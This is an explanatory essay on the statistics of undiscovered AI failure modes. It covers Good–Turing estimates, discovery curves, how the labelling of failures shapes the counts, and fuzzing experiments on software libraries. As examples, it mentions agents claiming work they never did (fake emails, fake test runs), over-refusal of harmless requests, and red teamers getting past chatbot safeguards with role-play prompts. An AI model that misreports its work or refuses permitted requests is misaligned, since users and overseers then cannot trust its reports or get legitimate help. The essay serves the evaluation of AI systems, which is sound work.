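# Estimating undiscovered AI failure modes from the rate at which new ones are found

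## Failure modes, discovery curves and the argument from slowing

Testers and users of AI systems keep finding new ways the systems fail. The statistics of undiscovered failure modes is an attempt to estimate, from the record of these discoveries, how much they have missed. Some of its methods came from ecologists counting species and others from wartime codebreakers, and software engineers adapted both to estimate how many bugs their testing had missed. The application to AI is recent. Developers cannot list in advance every way that a chatbot or an agent (a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, edit files or send messages) can go wrong, yet at some point they have to decide that they have tested enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) treats this decision as a trade-off between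 the time and resources that more testing takes and the undiscovered failures that the public will meet if testing stops.

The argument from slowing is that if new kinds of AI failure turn up less and less often, few important ones may remain.

### Failure events and failure modes

A failure event is a single occasion when a system fails, such as one harmful answer or one unauthorised action. A failure mode is a kind of failure, which can include many events. If a thousand lawyers each receive an invented court citation from the same chatbot, that makes a thousand failure events but, under most ways of sorting them, one failure mode. A language model hallucinates when it presents something false or made up as fact, and over-refuses when it declines a harmless request, such as one for advice on killing garden weeds. An agent makes a failed tool call when it sends another program a request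 in a form that program cannot use. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) includes all three among the clusters of error for which researchers have built specific remedies.

Researchers decide how to sort failures into categories. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish failure events from these categories, and both from the underlying modes, which nobody observes directly and which the categories only approximate. The resulting catalogues are short compared with the number of events behind them. ErrorAtlas, which Arbuzov and colleagues discuss, covers 83 models on 35 datasets and has 17 categories. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists 45 patterns of failure in agents that carry out research projects from the first idea to the written paper.

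Users come across some failures by accident, and people find others by deliberately searching for them. In red teaming, people or other AI models try to make a system misbehave so that its developer learns of the problem before an attacker or a customer does. Developers also run the system on tasks taken from past users' requests, or recruit volunteers to try it early. Effort is the amount of searching, measured in test inputs, hours or money. It can rise or fall from one month to the next, so it is not the same as calendar time.

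### The discovery curve

A discovery curve plots the cumulative number of distinct failure modes found against the number of events seen or the effort spent. The curve never falls, and it usually flattens because the common modes turn up early and later events mostly repeat them.

Moth counts show how a discovery curve flattens as the catch grows. *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals* (Fisher, Corbet and Williams, 1943) reports the moths that the entomologist C. B. Williams caught in a light trap at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station north of London, between 1933 and 1936. An eighth of the 1933 catch held, on average, 440 moths of about 90 species. An average full year gave 3,902 moths of 176 species. All four years together gave 15,609 moths of 240 species, so quadrupling the average year's catch added only 64 species.

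In each of those samples, Williams also counted the species represented by a single moth. There were about 36 in the average eighth of a year, about 40 in the average year and 35 in the four years combined. The number hardly changed even though the catch grew thirty-five-fold from the smallest samples to the largest.

A species or failure mode that appears exactly once in a record is a singleton, and one that appears exactly twice is a doubleton. Singletons and doubletons provide much of the information about what is missing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) explains why, using software testing, where a tool called a fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The rare kinds of behaviour found so far, and the amount of testing needed to find them, are a guide to the undiscovered kinds, which must be rarer still. Böhme treats this as a hypothesis, and the estimators he tested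 on six open-source programs performed well enough to support it.

### Butterflies and codebooks

This question predates software. In the early 1940s, the British naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he could expect to find if he went back. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) recounts the episode and notes that a good estimate would help to decide whether a return trip was worthwhile.

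Corbet had 620 species of butterfly, of which 118 had one specimen, 74 had two, 44 had three and 24 had four. He had stopped taking every specimen of a species once he had 24 of it, so his counts are reliable for the rare species but incomplete for the common ones. He had already noticed that, among the rarer species, the number with *n* specimens was close to a constant divided by *n*. Fisher replaced this rule with a series that also fitted the common species.

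At about the same time Alan Turing, working at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, faced a problem closely related to Corbet's. As one step in preparing a message for the Enigma cipher machine, German naval operators picked a group of three letters from a book and disguised it with one of nine tables. The codebreakers needed to know which table was in use that day. Because the operators' choices were far from random, the codebreakers could undo the disguise with each table in turn and see which one produced groups the operators often chose. According to a letter that Zabell (2023) quotes in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, the popular groups sat at the top of blocks of 25, particularly on the central pages.

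This test needed a probability for each of the 17,576 possible groups, but the sample of past choices was limited, and many groups had appeared once, twice or never. Giving the unseen groups a probability of zero would have been wrong. Turing's solution used the counts of the counts, meaning how many groups had appeared once, how many twice, and so on. Corbet had tabulated his butterflies in the same form.

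I. J. Good, Turing's statistical assistant, published the method in 1953 with Turing's permission but disguised its origin. Against its usual practice, the journal did not name his employer, the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) still described the method only in terms of sampling animals or words. In 2000, as Zabell recounts, Good disclosed its use against the naval Enigma. Good and a colleague, G. H. Toulmin, had already published a formula in 1956 that answers Corbet's question. It gives an estimate of about 75 new species from a second expedition as long as the first.

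### Three separate questions

Somebody who asks what testing has missed may want to know any of three things.

One is the discovery probability, which statisticians also call the missing mass. It is the chance that the next failure will be of a kind nobody has seen, and Turing's method estimates it. Li and colleagues instead work with the chance that the next *session* with a system produces an unseen kind of failure, and most sessions may produce no failure at all. If one session in ten produces a failure, and none produces more than one, their figure is a tenth of the discovery probability per failure.

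Another question is how many kinds remain undiscovered. Böhme cites an estimate of 8.7 million species on Earth, of which two centuries of classification have covered about 14%. Eriksson distinguishes how much one could ever discover from how much one will discover in a given amount of further searching, and remarks that people sometimes confuse the two. For software, this is the difference between the number of bugs that exist and the number that testers will find in the next few months.

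The last is how much harm the remaining failure modes could do. This depends on severity, meaning how much harm one event of a mode does. Counts of singletons and doubletons don't measure severity, so it has to be recorded separately.

Two systems can have the same discovery probability but very different numbers of undiscovered failure modes. If one system has a single undiscovered mode that accounts for one failure in a thousand, and another has a thousand undiscovered modes that each account for one failure in a million, the discovery probability is 0.1% for both. Neither the discovery probability nor the number of undiscovered modes measures severity, such as whether a mode garbles a table or deletes a customer's database.

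Such methods also apply only to certain types of event. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the engineer Alon Orlitsky contrasted problems that have a very large number of possible outcomes, each of them rare, with a single event that either happens or does not, such as a nuclear war. He described provable results for the first type, based on the work of Good and Turing, but argued that prediction is impossible for the second. Predicting whether the next failure will be of a new kind is a problem of the first type, while predicting whether a system will ever cause one particular disaster looks much more like the second.

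### An invented record

Suppose a company runs an AI agent and sorts 1,000 failure reports from its testers and users into 60 failure modes. It repairs nothing while collecting the reports, so a mode that has appeared once can appear again. The numbers are made up, but reports in real catalogues are also typically spread unevenly across modes.

| Times the mode appears | Number of modes | Reports they account for |
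|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 7 or more | 18 | 903 |
| Total | 60 | 1,000 |

The 18 most common modes account for nine in ten reports. The other 42 modes account for the remaining 97 reports, and 18 of those modes were reported only once. Nine of the 18 most common modes appear an odd number of times and nine an even number, which matters for one of the estimators.

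The table does not give the order in which the reports came in. If that order carried no information, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability, each report would be as likely to fall in the second 500 as in the first. A singleton would then have one chance in two of making its only appearance in the second half, a doubleton would have one chance in four of making both its appearances there, a mode with three reports would have one chance in eight, and so on. The expected number of modes that first appear in the second half is therefore 18/2 + 9/4 + 6/8 + 4/16 plus a few smaller terms, or about 12. The discovery curve would reach about 48 modes after the first 500 reports and about 60 after all 1,000.

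### The argument from slowing

The drop from forty-eight to twelve is sharp, and it might well reassure somebody at the company. Arbuzov and colleagues make a careful argument of a similar kind about a fixed deployment, such as a system that reviews contracts from one jurisdiction. They define such a deployment by its inputs, users, knowledge source, standard for an acceptable answer and time period, among other things. They postulate that within it, the number of named failure modes grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of failures observed, until it reaches a ceiling set by the deployment. If real growth is close to this logarithmic limit, then at the growth rate they use for planning, finding five more modes takes about 15 times as many observed failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many.

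Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as an empirical postulate and acknowledge that it has not been tested directly. Existing catalogues each give one total at one sample size. According to the paper, nobody has counted how many failure modes appear in increasingly large samples from a single fixed deployment. Arbuzov and colleagues want to know how many remedies it takes to remove most of the errors, which is a narrower aim than offering reassurance about danger.

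The argument from slowing is an inference from the shape of the discovery curve to the importance of the failure modes not yet found. A failure mode is important if its events do serious harm. Stated in full, the argument has five premises.

- (A) The people who keep the record count failure modes in the same way throughout.
- (B) Discovery is slowing because fewer modes are left, and not because people are searching less.
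- (C) The search can reach the modes that matter.
- (D) The system and the way people use it stay as they were.
- (E) The modes that are left are no more severe than the modes already found.

Conclusion: few important failure modes remain.

Premises A and B connect the curve to the number of undiscovered modes. Under A, 48 and 12 are counts of the same sort of thing, and B explains why the second count is smaller. Effort matters here because the curve for the invented record is plotted against reports and doesn't show how much work went into each one.

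Premise C is that the important failure modes lie within the reach of the search that produced the curve. A search's reach is the set of failure modes it has some chance of finding. A red team that works only in English, one message at a time, has a different reach from a million customers who hold long conversations in forty languages.

Premise D assumes that the pool of failure modes is closed, meaning that it stays fixed during the search. In an open pool, new modes appear during the search, for instance when the developer updates the model or connects it to a new tool. D also covers the period after the record ends, because the conclusion is about future failures.

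Premises A to D imply at most that few failure modes remain undiscovered. Premise E, that the undiscovered modes are no worse than the 60 on file, extends this conclusion to harm, because a small number of such modes can include only a small number of serious ones.

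## What counts as a new failure mode

Premise A is that the people who keep the record count failure modes the same way throughout. Moth collectors can nearly meet this condition without trying, because a moth in Williams's trap belonged to a species before he looked at it. Taxonomists argue over some borders, but two competent entomologists would sort nearly all of the catch alike. With failure reports, the person sorting them decides where one kind ends and the next begins. Suppose one agent tells its user that it has emailed a supplier when it has not, and another claims to have run a program's tests when it has not. One analyst files both reports under "claims work it did not do", while another opens one file for email and one for software testing. Neither has made a mistake, but their discovery curves now differ by one mode.

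### Events, categories, modes and remedies

Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish four levels of analysis, which are failure events, named categories, underlying modes, and the interventions engineers apply. Anyone with the logs and a test for failure can count events. Anyone can also count the categories in a catalogue, but the number depends on how finely its compilers divided the failures. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which two categories, AssertionError and NameError, cover 86.35% of the failures of 14 models on a set of short programming problems. Python reports an AssertionError whenever a program's output fails a test, so misread questions and logic errors both fall into that category.

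Nobody can count the underlying modes, and Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of how much the categories differ from those modes. Their logarithmic limit on discovery is meant to describe the underlying modes, but they have only category counts to calibrate it.

A count of remedies reflects what engineers have built so far, so it can differ from the number of ways a system can fail. One remedy can address several categories of failure. For example, giving a model a Python interpreter removes slips in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting, list handling and dates. One category can also need several remedies. In ErrorAtlas's category "missing required element", software that forces the output into a template will fix a missing field in a structured form, but it won't help if the model has ignored half of the question. The survey by Arbuzov and colleagues gives no remedy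 for some failures, such as those where the user wanted something else, so a count of remedies would leave them out.

A discovery curve for AI failures always plots named categories against events, so whoever names the categories partly determines its shape.

### One record, sorted three ways

An invented record of 1,000 reports has 18 singletons, which are failure modes reported exactly once. Turing's method estimates the discovery probability, the chance that the next report shows a new failure mode, by dividing the number of singletons by the number of reports. The estimate here is 18/1,000, or 1.8%. The next section explains why the method works.

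Suppose a senior analyst decides that ten of the 18 singletons are variants of modes the company already knows well, and merges each into one of the 18 common modes. The record still has 1,000 reports, but it now has 50 modes and eight singletons, and the estimate falls to 0.8%.

A colleague starts again from the original 60 modes and splits the most common one, "claims work it did not do", by type of work, because he thinks an agent that invents an email has little in common with one that invents a test result. The mode's 300 reports now fall into 40 narrower modes: 25 with one report, eight with two, and seven that share the other 259. The record now has 99 modes, 43 of them singletons, and the estimate rises to 4.3%.

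| Sorting | Modes | Singletons | Singletons over reports | Modes expected to appear first in the second 500 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 18 | 1.8% | 12 |
| Ten singletons merged into common modes | 50 | 8 | 0.8% | 7 |
| Commonest mode split into 40 | 99 | 43 | 4.3% | 27 |

The highest estimate from these thousand reports is more than five times the lowest, and more extreme labeling schemes would widen the gap. If any difference in detail makes a new mode, all 1,000 reports are singletons and the estimate is 100%. If the only category is "the agent failed", there are no singletons and the estimate is zero. Each figure correctly estimates the chance that the next report will need a new label under the scheme used, so quoting a figure without its scheme is misleading.

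Discovery slows in all three versions of the record, so a flattening curve is little evidence of how the reports were sorted. Singletons, which affect the estimates most, are also the reports whose classification is most open to dispute. The 200th report of an invented email clearly belongs with the others, but an odd report that doesn't closely resemble any other could go into its own category or the nearest existing one.

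Premise A requires only that the classification scheme stay the same from start to finish, not that it be the right one, but even this is hard to achieve. An analyst who sorts reports as they come in starts with no labels and has 48 by the halfway point, so it becomes tempting to file an unfamiliar failure under an existing one. If the analyst does this with half of the twelve new modes in the second 500 reports, the curve gains six modes instead of twelve, and discovery appears to slow by a factor of eight instead of four, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. A company can check for this by shuffling the reports, hiding their dates, having somebody sort them afresh, and then plotting when each label first appears in the original order of arrival. Any slowing that remains isn't caused by the growing list.

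### A curve for multi-agent debate

Arbuzov and colleagues found no plot of failure modes against sample size, but something close to one now exists. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which several language models, usually three, five or seven, answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, for up to five rounds in most tasks. The questions came from eight existing test sets covering finance, medicine, ethics, programming and general knowledge. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those lasted more than one round.

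Pitre and colleagues sort the failures in these 3,211 runs into six broad categories and 26 fine labels. For example, the broad category of consensus failure includes premature consensus, where the models agree too early without checking. Three of the most common fine labels are divided into 11 narrower ones, and one run can carry several labels. To see how quickly the fine labels appear as more runs are examined, the researchers drew ten random samples of runs at each sample size and recorded the average share of the labels found.

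| Failed runs sampled | Share of the 26 fine labels found | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% | 21.0 |
| 200 | 91.9% | 23.9 |
| 500 | 95.4% | 24.8 |
| 2,000 | 99.2% | 25.8 |
| 3,211 (all) | 100% | 26 |

The first 50 runs yielded 21 labels, and the next 3,161 yielded five more. The first 50 also revealed all six broad categories and all 11 narrower subdivisions. On its face, this pattern appears to strongly support the argument that a slowing rate of discovery means few failure modes remain to be found.

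Pitre and colleagues drew up the 26 labels from all 3,211 runs before they took any samples, so the curve of labels found against runs sampled has to reach 26 at its right-hand edge and cannot rise above it. It would level off in the same place if the debates had failed in 260 ways and the catalogue had names for only 26. The curve measures only how common the known labels are. All six broad categories appear within 50 runs because they are common. Even the rarest, communication failure, occurs in 456 of the runs, or one in seven, so a random sample of 50 would miss it about once in two thousand attempts.

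How the labels were made also matters. Pitre and colleagues chose the six broad categories in advance. A language model then summarised each failed run and generated three to eight short tags for it, and software merged tags with similar wording. For each broad category, the model suggested five or six finer labels from a sample of 50 tags, and the researchers tidied these labels by hand. Tags that fitted none of the labels were clustered, and another model decided whether any cluster should get its own label. It was told to prefer existing labels and given the instruction "Do not preserve tiny one-off labels as final taxonomy labels."

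That rule sensibly keeps the catalogue readable, but it removes the evidence that an unseen-species estimate needs. Of the 26 labels, only sycophancy (deferring to another agent instead of judging independently) occurs in a single run, and the next rarest occurs in five. One singleton among some 15,000 label assignments would put the discovery probability below 0.01%, but the figure is that low largely because of the instruction.

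Pitre and colleagues also tested more directly what the catalogue misses. They picked 200 failed runs and had three people describe what went wrong in each one, in their own words, before seeing any labels. When the researchers matched these descriptions to the catalogue, 93.4% of the errors fitted a fine label and 98.1% fitted a broad category. So roughly one error in fifteen that a person noticed had no fine label, about a thousand times the rate that the lone singleton suggests. But the 200 runs came from the same collection that produced the labels, and the researchers did the matching themselves. Both facts would tend to make the fit look better than it would be on new runs.

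A change of procedure can easily look like a change in the system. For comparison with the failed debates, the researchers also labelled 500 that had ended with the right answer, using a prompt that did not reveal the outcome. Communication failures appeared in 34.6% of these debates but only 18.4% of the failed ones. Pitre and colleagues attribute most of the difference to minor faults that the new prompt picked up and the old one missed. A company that rewrote its sorting prompt halfway through a year of reports would similarly change the slope of its discovery curve, even if the system stayed the same.

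### Leaving the sorting to an algorithm

An algorithm can apply the same rule to every report. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for questions a model gets wrong and groups the failures automatically. A language model writes a short account of each error, and a second program turns the question and this account into a point in space, so that similar failures lie close together. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN then finds dense patches of points. Each patch becomes a candidate failure mode, which a language model then describes. Failures outside any patch are "noise".

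For five target models, the clustering algorithm left between 31.7% and 50.5% of the failures outside any cluster, as noise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest share, with about 149 failures in 11 clusters and roughly as many in none. Dropping isolated cases suits Huang and colleagues, who want to find recurring weaknesses and define a failure mode as a recurring pattern, but it does not suit an estimate of what remains unseen. An analyst working by hand might have filed many of the isolated failures as singletons. Counting every noise point as a singleton gives an estimated discovery probability between 32% and 51%, while ignoring the noise gives zero, because the algorithm never reports a mode with one or two members.

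Someone also has to choose the algorithm's settings. Huang and colleagues varied the smallest number of failures that can form a cluster (from 3 to 15) and the number of close neighbours a point needs to count as part of a dense patch (from 1 to 9). For every pair of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting, they measured how often the pair stayed together under the others. The average was between 55% and 82% for the four models they tested, and they conclude that the clusters are robust. This is fair evidence that the cores of the large clusters hold together, but it doesn't show that the number of clusters stays the same, and they don't report that number for the different settings. In their main results for four models, the average cluster had between 10.6 and 13.6 failures. With a minimum of 15, a cluster of that size could not exist, and its members would have to join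 a larger cluster or become noise, so the number of clusters must depend on the setting.

The count of failure modes also depends on how many failures the clustering algorithm is given. Across 12 models, Huang and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.864) between a model's error rate and its number of clusters, which they interpret as a sign that weaker models fail in more diverse ways. They also report 16 clusters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, and five for GPT-5.2, from late 2025, and suggest that newer models are eliminating whole categories of error. They may be right, but more failures will produce more clusters above any minimum size, even if the models fail in equally varied ways. Each model answered 100 questions on each of four benchmarks, so the older model's 75% error rate gives about 300 failures to cluster and the newer model's 29% gives about 115. That is 5.3 clusters per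 hundred failures for the older model and 4.3 for the newer one, a much smaller gap than 16 against five.

### A coarse scheme that stays fixed

Someone can still compare one month with the next using a list of failure modes that stays fixed, even if it isn't the true list. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, built their catalogue of 17 categories with this in mind. They sampled about 7,000 wrong answers and had a language model name the first major error in each, then group those names into categories over several rounds. The method can keep dividing each category into finer ones or stop early. For ErrorAtlas they froze the top level, so that other researchers can sort new failures into the same 17 categories without adding more. Coarse categories are also easier to apply consistently. When annotators in the debate study used the catalogue, their overlap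 was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for fine labels, where 1 is perfect agreement.

An estimate at this level is meaningful because, if nearly all new failures fit one of 17 headings, a developer can reasonably plan remedies around those headings, which is the use Arbuzov and colleagues have in mind. But the scheme needs a place for failures that fit none of them. In ErrorAtlas's sorting step, the language model is told to put each error in the most appropriate category, so the count of new kinds stays at zero whatever the system does. Pitre and colleagues let their model leave a tag unmapped in the main sorting steps, and a growing number of unmapped tags would at least be a warning that the scheme no longer fits.

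A coarse estimate misses the variety within each category, where dangerous new failures are likely to be. ErrorAtlas, for example, has a single category for misuse of tools. It covers both an agent that requests a weather forecast with the date in the wrong format and an agent that empties a company's customer database. If the weather error came first, the database error adds nothing to the discovery curve. Premise A can hold fully and the curve can stay flat for years while the system misuses its tools in new and worse ways. For the curve to bear on harm, the categories have to be fine enough that a failure with new and serious consequences gets its own label. With categories that fine, sorters agree less often, singletons are more common, and discovery has usually slowed much less.

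## The chance that the next failure is a new kind

A flattening discovery curve shows that new kinds of failure are turning up less often than before, but not how likely the next failure is to be a new kind. A company deciding whether to keep testing needs to know this discovery probability. Turing's method, usually called the Good–Turing estimate, puts it at 18/1,000, or 1.8%, for the invented record.

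### Where the formula comes from

Suppose that a failure mode accounts for a share *p* of all failures. The chance that any one report belongs to some other mode is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* reports belong to other modes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the mode is missing from the record, it adds *p* to the chance that the next report will be of a new kind. On average, then, it adds *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ, and adding this up over every mode gives:

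expected discovery probability = sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ over all modes

Nobody can work out this sum directly, because it depends on the shares of modes that nobody has seen. But singletons lead to almost the same sum. A mode is a singleton if one report belongs to it and the other *n* − 1 do not. Any of the *n* reports could be the one, so the chance is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over every mode gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by *n* gives:

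expected singletons ÷ *n* = sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ over all modes

The two sums differ only in the exponent. With a record of 1,000 reports, a mode that causes one failure in 1,000 adds about 0.037% to each sum.

The same result follows without algebra. If we remove one report from the file, the other 999 include its failure mode unless it is one of the 18 singletons. Each of those 18 would have been new if it had arrived last, so 18 in 1,000 is a fair guide to the chance that the next report will show a new mode.

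Strictly, this estimate applies to a record of 999 reports, so it is slightly too high for a record of 1,000. In *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) cite a proof that this error is never more than 1/*n* on average, or 0.1 percentage points here. In *How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2025) derive the exact error. The main correction is to subtract the number of doubletons divided by the number of possible pairs of reports. With nine doubletons and 499,500 pairs, that lowers the estimate by about 0.002 percentage points, which the company can ignore.

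*When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, simulates Turing's codebook problem. A program drew 2,000 three-letter groups from the 17,576 possible, some of them much more likely than others. Of the groups drawn, 802 came up exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next draw would be a new group was 802/2,000, or 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 draws, 41.2% were groups that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

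### Per failure or per session

The 1.8% is a chance per failure report. The formula also gives a chance per session if the company counts "nothing went wrong" as another, very common kind of event. Suppose the 1,000 reports came from 200,000 sessions with the company's agent, with at most one report per session. There are still 18 singletons, but *n* is now 200,000, so the estimated chance that the next session produces a new kind of failure is 0.009%, or about one in 11,000.

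Both figures describe the same agent, although the second sounds much more reassuring. If the agent handles 10,000 sessions a day, it produces about 50 failures a day. On either calculation, the company should expect an average of about 0.9 new failure modes a day, at least at first. A discovery probability is hard to interpret unless the developer also states its unit, such as a failure or a session, and how many of those units to expect.

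The per-session figure also depends on people noticing failures. If the agent invents a fact and the user believes it, the session is recorded as having no failures.

### The standard error

The number of singletons is partly luck, and a second batch of 1,000 reports from the same agent would have a few more or a few less. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the average squared error of the estimate is approximately:

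(1/*n*) × [2 × doubletons/*n* + (singletons/*n*) × (1 − singletons/*n*)]

When the estimate is small, the square root of this is close to √(singletons + 2 × doubletons) divided by *n*. For the invented record that is √36/1,000, or 0.6 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of 1.8% gives a range from 0.6% to 3.0%, so the company can't tell whether to expect a new kind of failure every 33 reports or every 170. Re-sorting the reports gave a wider range, with estimates from 0.8% to 4.3% after merging or splitting a few modes.

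A better formula would not help much. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, for large samples of *n* reports, the average squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is at most about 0.62/*n*, regardless of how many modes there are or how common each is. They also prove that no method can guarantee better than 0.25/*n*. For 1,000 reports, these limits correspond to typical errors of 2.5 and 1.6 percentage points. Lee and Böhme wrote a program that searches for a better formula for each sample. The formulas it found had about 80% of Good–Turing's squared error, which makes the typical error about a tenth smaller.

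### What the estimate requires

The derivation holds regardless of how many modes exist or how common each one is. This is an advantage over Fisher's treatment of the Malayan butterflies, in which he assumed that the numbers of common and rare species follow a particular pattern.

The estimate also doesn't require similar inputs to produce similar results. In the early 1990s the computer scientist John Rushby argued that software's lack of this smoothness was a fatal problem for extrapolating from tests. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because it behaves smoothly between them, but a program can work for one input and fail for the next. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, replies that modern statistical methods don't assume smoothness. Good–Turing uses only how often each kind of behaviour has appeared. A flaw that one input in a trillion triggers will almost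 certainly escape testing, but it adds only one part in a trillion to the discovery probability. The estimate is still right about the chance of meeting something new, though it doesn't measure how bad that flaw would be.

The derivation assumes that reports are independent. If a tester finds an odd failure and repeats it to confirm it, the file now has two reports of that mode and one fewer singleton. If testers did this for nine of the company's 18 singletons, the estimate would fall to about 0.9%, although nobody had learned anything about the undiscovered modes. The company should count such confirmations as part of the original report. A similar problem arises when a screenshot circulates online and prompts hundreds of people to try the same trick.

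Language models often give different answers to the same question, but this alone doesn't break the assumption. In discussing "flaky" tests, which pass on one run and fail on another, Böhme distinguishes programs that are merely random, which the statistics can handle, from programs in which one test changes the conditions for the next. An agent that keeps notes between sessions, or edits files that it will use again, is the second kind. His remedy is to restore the program and its environment to the same state before each test.

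Each mode's share of failures also has to stay the same throughout the record and afterwards. The shares change if the developer updates the model, a new group of customers starts using it, or engineers repair modes as reports come in. And the sorting of failures into modes has to be consistent, as premise A requires.

### A week of testing an image library

Böhme once met representatives of a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices as secure. The certification scheme did not specify how much testing was enough or how much remaining risk was acceptable. The representatives told him that deciding when to stop testing was mostly a matter of experience.

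In an example of a better approach, Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many web browsers use to read images. Each test input followed a path through the program's code, and he treated the paths as the species. A second tool made the program crash whenever an input caused a memory error, the sort of fault attackers exploit.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
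|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

Between the two readings, the fuzzer found about 150 new paths in 61 million inputs, or one for every 400,000. That rate is between the two estimates, as it should be if the rate was falling. After seven days and 973 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths and had never crashed the program. The estimated total comes from a formula by the statistician Anne Chao.

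The clean result means that no path seen so far had led to a crash, so an input that crashed the program would have to be of a new kind. The chance of a crash on the next input therefore can't be higher than the estimated chance of a new kind of input, which was less than one in a million after a day. This limit covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate and errors the second tool can detect.

The last row of the table is the figure that AFL shows its users, the time since the last discovery. By this measure, new paths seemed to be arriving faster after 24 hours than after 12, although they had become about nine times rarer. Böhme found that the measure could change by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds. Taking the median of the last 11 waits between discoveries only reduced the swings to a factor of between ten and 1,000.

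It performs so badly because it depends on a single wait, and waits for rare events vary widely. With a discovery probability of 1.8%, the company would wait 56 reports on average for its next new failure mode, but one wait in ten would last more than 125 reports and one in ten would end within six. A month without a new failure mode may therefore just be a long wait. Singletons give a more reliable estimate because they combine evidence from many rare modes.

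Böhme also ran the fuzzer AFL on six programs, including OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, ten times each, for 100 hours per run. AFL has an optional rule that, after 100 cycles through its stored inputs, stops testing once a full cycle finds no new path. This rule would have stopped the OpenSSL runs after six hours, when AFL had found 1,041 paths on average. It found about 400 more by hour 100.

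### Testing that learns from what it finds

When an input takes a new path, AFL stores it and creates later inputs by altering it, so paths close to a recent discovery become easier to reach. The distribution of inputs therefore changes during a run, and Böhme calls the resulting distortion adaptive bias. Ten minutes into one run on the image library, the fuzzer had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

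Adaptive search can also produce a curve that flattens and then rises again. One of Böhme's ten 100-hour runs on the image library seemed to have levelled off at about 2,000 paths, but after roughly 65 hours it jumped to about 2,500. A jump like this can happen when the fuzzer finds a particular value that the program checks for before continuing. Until then, the discovery curve makes the search look nearly complete. This is a problem for premise B of the argument from slowing, because discovery had slowed without the paths running out.

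Böhme found that the distortion generally shrinks as testing goes on, because the mix of inputs changes more slowly as discoveries become rarer. Later results were less encouraging. Lee and Böhme (2025) tested two estimators designed for adaptive fuzzing on eight programs in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. The first ignores singletons from before the latest addition to the stored inputs, and its estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 for every program. The second makes a separate estimate for each stored input and combines them, and its estimates were too high by a factor of about 70 on average.

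Red teams also search adaptively. A tester who gets past a chatbot's safeguards with a role-play prompt will try more role-play prompts, and each success changes where the team looks next. A Good–Turing estimate calculated from the team's log is therefore unreliable even for predicting whether the team's next failure will be a new kind. A random sample of ordinary sessions would suit the method much better, though it would miss failures that only a determined attacker would provoke.

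### When one session reveals several failures

The derivation assumes that each event belongs to exactly one kind. A test input usually executes many statements, however, and one conversation with an AI system can go wrong in several ways. Lee and Böhme set out what happens then as a chain of inequalities:

chance of a new bug ≤ chance of anything new ≤ expected number of new things per test

The first step holds because a new bug is itself something new. The second holds because a test that reveals five new things counts once towards the probability but five times towards the expected number. When a test can reveal more than one thing, the number of singletons divided by the number of tests estimates the expected number of new things per test, not the probability that a test reveals anything new.

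To show how large the gap can be, Lee and Böhme describe an imaginary program with one rarely used branch that contains about 1,000 linked steps. After 99 tests there are four singletons, and the estimate is 0.04. The 100th test enters the branch and executes all of its steps, so the number of singletons jumps to 1,021. The estimate becomes 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

Lee and Böhme correct for this by counting the tests that contain at least one singleton instead of the singletons themselves. In the example, the count rises from two to three and the estimate from 0.02 to 0.03. They adapted the idea from the statisticians Ma and Chao, who had been thinking about Chinese poems, in which rhyme makes certain characters tend to appear together.

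To measure the gain, they ran non-adaptive fuzzing on the eight programs, 20 times each. At each point they compared the estimate with what happened when the fuzzer ran that many more tests. For the median program, the corrected estimate had about a fifth of Good–Turing's error. It had a fiftieth of the error on the database program SQLite, but was barely better on libpng, an image library where singletons rarely came in groups. The difference affects when testers stop. For SQLite, the chance of finding something new fell below one in 10,000 after about five and a half hours. The corrected estimate reached that level about 20 minutes later, but the Good–Turing estimate was still above it when the experiment ended at 24 hours.

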